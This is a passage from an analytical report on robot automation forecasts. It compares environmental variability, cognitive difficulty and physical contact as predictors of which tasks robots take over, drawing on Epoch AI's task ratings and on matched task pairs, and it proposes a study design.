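| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None, according to Brooks |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

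In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. The format helps him because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology comes early. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect score today. Brooks made few predictions with a latest date, which are a stricter test. He now considers one of them, that a city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, to be in "grave danger".

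Brooks's taxi prediction for 2032 is the clearest error. Driverless taxi passengers in several cities can already choose where to get in and out. Brooks argues that Waymo hasn't delivered what the industry promised, because remote staff can give its cars instructions and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He describes the service fairly, but the cars still do the driving.

His pessimism about homes has been more accurate. He points to steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture, and notes that demonstration videos use tidy sets with wide walkways and nobody around. His claim that no lab has shown a robot getting around ordinary homes is slightly overstated, since Physical Intelligence's robot tidied rooms in unfamiliar homes, although nobody has shown it climbing stairs. Elderly care involves physical contact with frail people as well as varied surroundings, so slow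 automation there wouldn't show which of the two matters more.

In 2025, Brooks made the bolder prediction that the dexterity of humanoid robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This forecast is about physical contact rather than environmental variability. It now looks like the prediction on his list most likely to be wrong, given the rapid gains on precision tasks in the autumn of 2026.

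### Whether varied settings attracted the most optimism

If forecasters' errors come from underestimating variation, their forecasts for varied settings should have been the most over-optimistic. The table applies the three-level variability scale to the physical forecasts that can be scored. It also includes a forecast from Elon Musk, who said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

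| Forecast | Variability | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues (2003): machines replace many pickers and sorters | 1 or 2 | Too early for picking from shelves |
| Frey and Osborne (2013): machines can do a dishwasher's or sewing machine operator's job | 2 | Too early by at least 13 years |
| Researcher survey (2016): laundry folding by 2022 | 2 | Too early by at least 4 years |
| South Korean ministry: a robot in every home by 2013 | 3 | Too early by at least 13 years |
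| Musk (2019): a million robotaxis in 2020 | 3 | Too early by at least 6 years |
| Levy and Murnane (2004): driving in traffic resists automation | 3 | Too late |
| Brooks (2018): no taxis that stop anywhere before 2032 | 3 | Too late by several years |

All three forecasts for the less varied settings were too early, while those for the most varied settings were evenly split between too early and too late. Both forecasts that were too late concerned driving, which needs little precise contact. The forecaster's position seems to predict the direction of the error at least as well as the setting does. A carmaker and a ministry promoting an industry made forecasts that were too early, while people who judged by how hard the engineering looked made forecasts that were too late.

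Seven forecasts are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. Three are about driving, and I chose all seven because they are well known, which favours spectacular mistakes. Correct but unremarkable forecasts, such as one that car factories would buy more welding robots, are less likely to be remembered. For surgery and building sites, I know of no prominent dated forecast whose deadline has passed.

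McKinsey's estimates allow a better comparison, because they are the only pair here in which the same people rated both kinds of setting by the same method. For predictable work, McKinsey's 78% is close to Anthropic's 2026 estimate that robots can do 74% of physical work in at least some setting. For unpredictable work, Anthropic found that the tasks robots can do in such settings take up about 1% of all working time. If unpredictable physical work takes up 12% of working time, as McKinsey estimated, robots can do roughly 8% of it where it now happens, a third of the 25% that McKinsey thought possible ten years earlier. The overestimate is therefore larger for unpredictable work, though part of that gap may come from definitions, since McKinsey's figure allowed for adapting the technology and perhaps the workplace too.

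## Comparing the two predictors on the same tasks

Comparing the two predictors requires a single list of tasks that scores each one for variability and cognitive difficulty and records how far robots have got with it. The most convenient is Rivière and Denain's list, published for Epoch AI in February 2026. On that list, low variability predicts the order of automation slightly better than low cognitive difficulty, but neither predicts it nearly as well as a cruder measure, whether the robot has to handle anything. The list is short, though, and adding or rescoring a few tasks changes the result a lot.

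### Epoch AI's 14 ratings

Rivière and Denain chose five industrial, six household and three navigation tasks. They wanted tasks that matter economically, use skills other work also needs, and had been attempted by robots often enough to assess. For each task they defined what counted as doing it, looked for the best robot of any shape, reviewed the evidence on its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and assigned one of the five deployment stages. The ratings are their judgements of public demonstrations and deployments, with some help from interviews with roboticists. They didn't test any robots themselves.

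| Task | What counts as doing it | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Move items of differing weight and fragility, with over 99% reliability | 5, production |
| Navigating underwater | Survey or inspect at 50 m or deeper, without handling anything | 5, production |
| Moving a person through a building | Reach a place on another floor, using lifts and doors | 4, pilot |
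| Delivering food | Carry a meal at least 500 m, in at most twice a person's time | 4, pilot |
| Sorting packages | Turn, spread and move mixed packages well enough to replace a worker | 3, validated in the lab |
| Folding laundry | Fold basic clothes, sheets and towels, in at most ten times a person's time | 3, validated in the lab |
| Tidying a bedroom | Put loose items away and make the bed | 3, validated in the lab |
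| Cabling a desktop computer | Connect three types of cable so that the computer starts | 2, limited lab result |
| Inserting small objects | Fit unfamiliar keys, straws or cards into their slots | 2, limited lab result |
| Watering plants | Water unfamiliar plants with an ordinary can | 2, limited lab result |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Load the dishwasher, put things away and clear the surfaces | 2, limited lab result |
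| Taking out the trash | Remove and close the bag, then carry it to an outdoor bin | 2, limited lab result |
| Assembling furniture | Build an unfamiliar IKEA piece in at most four times a person's time | 1, research fragment |
| Cooking simple meals | Make a sandwich, pasta and salad, and learn similar recipes from under ten demonstrations | 1, research fragment |

Some of these tasks have much stricter definitions than others. A laundry robot can be ten times slower than a person and still qualify, while a sorting robot has to replace a worker. Cooking came last partly because its definition requires a robot to learn new recipes quickly, which Rivière and Denain acknowledge makes it harder than assembling furniture.

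They also treated partial successes differently. Kitchen cleaning stayed at stage 2 because no single robot had done all three parts of it. Moving a person through a building reached stage 4, although no single robot had done all of that either, since airport wheelchairs carried people and hospital robots used the lifts.

### What has moved since February

Robots now sort packages outside the lab. China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (2026) described eight robots on test in August. They fed 800 parcels an hour onto the sorting belts, with a target of 1,600 by mid-2027, close to a person's speed. By late November, according to Gasgoo's *45 Robotera M7 Embodied Robots Start Work at China Post in Hangzhou* (2026), a Hangzhou mail centre had 45 robots from the company Robotera and had exceeded 1,500 items an hour. That is presumably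 the speed of each robot, since 1,500 an hour for all 45 would mean one item per robot every 108 seconds. Robotera's machines also work at 11 postal sites in Guangdong province.

These robots mainly pick up small packages and put them on a belt, which is only part of the rated task. They also handle only a small share of the mail. Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) reports that China Post's Guangzhou centre processes about 6.5 million items a day. One robot working 20 hours at 1,200 items an hour would handle 0.4% of that. Stage 4 therefore seems right for sorting at the end of 2026.

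Laundry folding is near the pilot stage. In July, Weave Robotics launched Isaac 1, a $7,999 wheeled robot without fingers that folds laundry and tidies (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*). The company expected to make the first deliveries late in the year. In August, 凤凰网科技 reported that some of the new laundry robots still needed several minutes per garment and could fail on unfamiliar types of clothing.

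Other household ratings may be out of date too. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford's finding that robots still failed at about 88% of household tasks. Five months later, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) covered a sixfold rise in the humanoid maker Figure's success rate on chores. The two reports are compatible, since a rate can only rise sixfold if it starts below 17%. The ratings for precise insertion may be the next to change. Nine of the ten best systems on Playground's index in late November were less than three months old, so Rivière and Denain couldn't have considered them.

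### Concordance, one pair at a time

In February, robots were further along at package sorting (stage 3) than at taking out the trash (stage 2). Ranking the tasks by environmental variability predicts this order, because sorting happens in a more controlled place. Ranking them by cognitive difficulty would wrongly put trash ahead, since taking it out requires less thought.

Repeating this for every pair gives the concordance, which is the share of pairs that a predictor gets right. Fourteen tasks make 91 pairs (14 × 13 ÷ 2), but 16 are excluded because both tasks are at the same stage, which leaves 75. Pairs that a predictor scores equally are also excluded for that predictor, so the two predictors are assessed on different sets of pairs.

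### Scoring the tasks

The scores below are judgements made for this reference, and other people would score some tasks differently. Variability uses the three-level scale, from workplaces arranged around the robot (1) to surroundings that nobody controls (3). Cognitive difficulty is 0 if the worker can see at once what to do, and 1 if the worker has to plan several steps, keep track of progress or choose between options. The number after each task is its stage in February.

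| | Cognitive difficulty 0 | Cognitive difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variability 1 | Warehouse picking (5) | Package sorting (3) |
| Variability 2 | Inserting small objects (2) | Computer cabling (2), furniture (1), moving a person (4) |
| Variability 3 | Plants (2), trash (2), laundry (3) | Cooking (1), kitchen (2), bedroom (3), food delivery (4), underwater (5) |

Package sorting is a borderline case. A conveyor belt built for people would normally be level 2, but a sorting centre can arrange its belts, lighting and containers to suit a robot.

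The three navigation tasks count as needing no contact, and the other eleven as contact tasks. The results below show how many pairs are in the right order.

| Predictor of earlier automation | All 14 tasks | The 11 contact tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low variability | 26 of 45 (58%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Low cognitive difficulty | 18 of 36 (50%) | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| No contact | 30 of 32 (94%) | |

Across all 14 tasks, cognitive difficulty predicts no better than guessing, and variability predicts only slightly better. Among the contact tasks, cognitive difficulty predicts slightly better than variability.

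The most direct comparison uses only the pairs of tasks on which variability and cognitive difficulty disagree. Variability is right in six of the ten. If the pairs were independent, random guessing would do at least that well 38% of the time. They aren't independent, because all six involve either package sorting or moving a person through a building. Without those two tasks, cognitive difficulty would be right in every remaining disagreement.

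Variability's 67% comes mostly from the 16 pairs that include one of the two level 1 tasks, picking and sorting, all of which it gets right. It is right in only 2 of the 11 pairs that compare level 2 with level 3. The contact tasks of cabling a computer, fitting a key and assembling furniture take place in more orderly surroundings than a stranger's bedroom or laundry basket, yet robots had made no more progress on them, and usually less. All three require parts to fit together closely, while a folded shirt can be a centimetre out.

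Cognitive difficulty's 73% has a similar weakness. Ten of its 16 correct pairs include furniture or cooking, the two tasks at the bottom of the list, and the predictor gets only half of the other pairs right. Both tasks take many steps, and long tasks are harder for robots even when each step needs little thought. So a score of 1 may partly measure a task's length.

The contact result is much harder to attribute to chance. The three navigation tasks are all among the four most advanced on the list. If contact had nothing to do with a task's stage, three tasks drawn at random would all come from the top four only 1 time in 91. Navigation is probably further along because it tolerates larger position errors. But Rivière and Denain specified that the underwater task needs no handling, and they picked all three navigation tasks knowing that robots were already doing this kind of work.

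### How much the scores matter

The next table changes a few scores or stages at a time and recalculates everything.

| Change | Low variability | Low cognitive difficulty | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 45 (58%) | 18 of 36 (50%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Sorting and laundry move up to pilot | 26 of 43 (60%) | 19 of 35 (54%) | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Warehouse picking moves down to pilot | 24 of 44 (55%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
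| Sorting gets variability 2 and cognitive difficulty 0 | 24 of 42 (57%) | 21 of 39 (54%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Underwater gets variability 1 and cognitive difficulty 0 | 37 of 51 (73%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Variability levels 1 and 2 merge | 19 of 37 (51%) | 18 of 36 (50%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Three scripted factory tasks join the list | 59 of 78 (76%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 30 of 38 (79%) |

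Updating the stages to late 2026 changes the results little. Moving warehouse picking down to the pilot stage, which fits Amazon's early record with Vulcan, makes contact a perfect predictor and slightly weakens the other two.

Changing the score of the underwater task to level 1 is enough to raise the variability predictor's result from 58% to 73%. A forecaster could argue for level 1 because the open sea has so little to hit that it hardly varies in any way a survey vehicle has to respond to. But that score is tempting mainly because we now know that the vehicles work. Someone scoring the sea in 1980 would probably have put it at level 3.

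Some workplaces may score low on variability because someone rearranged them for a robot, which would make variability look like a better predictor than it is. Merging levels 1 and 2 of the scale tests for this. Variability's accuracy then falls to 51%, no better than guessing, so the little it predicts on this list depends on distinguishing workplaces built around robots from workplaces built for people.

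The last row matters most because it adds back some of the scripted work that Rivière and Denain left out: fitting windshields on an assembly line, stacking identical boxes and moving vials between fixed positions in a drug factory. All three are contact tasks with low variability and low cognitive difficulty, and all have long been in production. Adding them raises variability to 76% and cognitive difficulty to 70%, and lowers contact to 79%. The selection effect Narayanan described therefore matters a lot on this list.

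The list is also a poor test of cognitive difficulty because none of the 14 tasks takes years to learn. The scores of 0 and 1 separate easy tasks from slightly harder ones, and adding hip surgery would stretch the scale much further. The ratings also describe a single date, so they can't show when a task reached its stage. The list treats survey vehicles and Amazon's picking robots as tied, although the vehicles have worked commercially since about 2000 and the robots only since 2024.

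### Matched pairs

Comparing two tasks that differ mainly in one respect is another way to separate the explanations. The table does this with pairs of tasks from surgery, warehouses and field work. In each pair, robots got further with the first task or began doing it sooner.

| Robots did this first | This came later or hasn't happened | Roughly the same in both | What the pair favours |
|---|---|---|---|
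| Milling a clamped thigh bone | Stitching a bowel | Surgeons' training, contact with tissue | Low variability |
| Milling a clamped thigh bone | Drawing blood | Precise contact with the body | Low variability, and not low cognitive difficulty |
| Removing prostate tissue with a water jet | Stitching a bowel | Soft tissue that moves | No gripping or joining |
| Carrying shelves on a closed floor | Moving carts among people | Employer, kind of movement | Low variability |
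| Picking from the top of open containers | Picking from banded fabric bins | Range of products | Less precise contact |
| Unloading boxes | Loading boxes | The boxes | Less precise placement |
| Hauling rock on mine roads | Driving passengers on public roads | Steering a vehicle | Low variability |
| Driving on city streets | Driving on freeways | Car and software | Low speed, and not low variability |
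| Spraying apple trees | Picking apples | Orchard, weather | No contact |
| Killing weeds with a laser | Picking soft fruit | Having to find each plant or fruit | No contact |

Automation of box unloading is now far ahead of automation of loading. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots unload about 800,000 boxes a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Robots that load boxes are mostly still in pilots.

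Four pairs favour variability and five favour looser contact or none, but the count is weak evidence because the pairs were chosen after the outcomes were known. In the later task of each variability pair, something moves while the machine is working: the bowel, a vein, pedestrians or traffic. None of the four pairs is about clutter or unfamiliar rooms. Movement may therefore delay robots more than the kinds of variation that most robot benchmarks measure, though mistakes on public roads also have more serious consequences than mistakes in a mine.

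Cognitive difficulty is not the better predictor for any of the pairs, but nearly all of them match tasks of about equal cognitive difficulty, so they barely test it. The exception is blood drawing, where cognitive difficulty predicts the wrong order. A fairer set would include pairs that share surroundings and contact but differ in cognitive difficulty, and these are hard to find. The closest in Epoch AI's list are the six household tasks, which all have variability 3 and involve contact. Cognitive difficulty correctly orders four of the six untied pairs among them.

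### A better test

A better test could start from the fair sample described earlier, drawn at random from O*NET's physical tasks and scored by people who don't follow robotics. It would then track those tasks for years. The tasks would first need to be split into narrower ones. In an article on tracking automation at AI companies, Epoch AI found O*NET's tasks for research scientists far too broad, and the same is true of manual work. Cleaning rooms, for example, has no single date of automation, because robots vacuum floors long before they make beds.

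The scorers would work from a description and photographs of the workplace as it is now. Two of them would score every task separately so that the researchers could see how often they agree. *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* instead built its index partly on experts' views of which jobs suit robots that work beside people. That helps a manager who is choosing a robot, but in this test the scores would partly reflect the outcome they are meant to predict. The scorers should rate contact, the harm from a mistake and the labour cost per site separately from variability. They should also rate how many people are nearby, since jobs done close to others tend to involve complex interaction and expose people to injury by a machine, as Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias.

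Another group, who hadn't seen the scores, would check once a year whether each task had reached production. The definition of production would be fixed at the start, for example as paid use at ten or more sites without anyone steering the robot. Counting deployments is cheaper than testing robots, since *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* notes that evaluations tend to be extremely expensive.

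In a study running from, say, 2027 to 2037, most tasks would still be unautomated at the end, and how the researchers treat those tasks would greatly affect the comparison.

- Task A reaches production in 2030 and task B never does. A came first, whatever happens to B later, so the pair counts.
- Tasks C and D are both unautomated in 2037. Nobody knows which will come first, so the pair drops out.
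- Task E disappears in 2032 because employers stop needing it. It still counts as later than A, but not as earlier or later than a task that robots take over in 2035.

Excluding unautomated tasks would be a serious mistake. If varied tasks are automated late, most of them would be excluded, leaving the study to compare tasks that differ little in variability. Statisticians call the unautomated tasks censored, and medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

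The standard method for such data can also separate predictors that overlap. It models the chance that a task reaches production in a given year, if it hasn't already, as

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*aV* + *bC* + *cK*)

where *V*, *C* and *K* are the task's scores for variability, cognitive difficulty and contact, and *h*₀(*t*) is the chance for a task that scores zero on all three. The data determine *a*, *b* and *c*. If *a* came out at −0.7, each extra level of variability would halve a task's chance of automation in any year, because exp(−0.7) is about 0.5, for tasks with equal thought and contact. The claim about variability predicts that *a* is clearly negative and that variability improves the forecasts more than *C* does.

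The number of automated tasks limits how small an effect the study can detect. Suppose half of the tasks are varied and half aren't, and variation halves the yearly chance of automation. The study would need about 65 tasks to be automated in production to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a tenth of the sample were automated within ten years, the study would have to start with about 650 tasks. If variation cut the chance by only 30%, it would need about 250 automated tasks and a sample of 2,500.

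Researchers could get an answer sooner by scoring an old list of tasks, such as the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which O*NET replaced. That list also includes work that machines have since taken over completely. But almost anyone scoring it today would know that robots weld cars and people still make hotel beds, and that knowledge would be hard to keep out of the scores.
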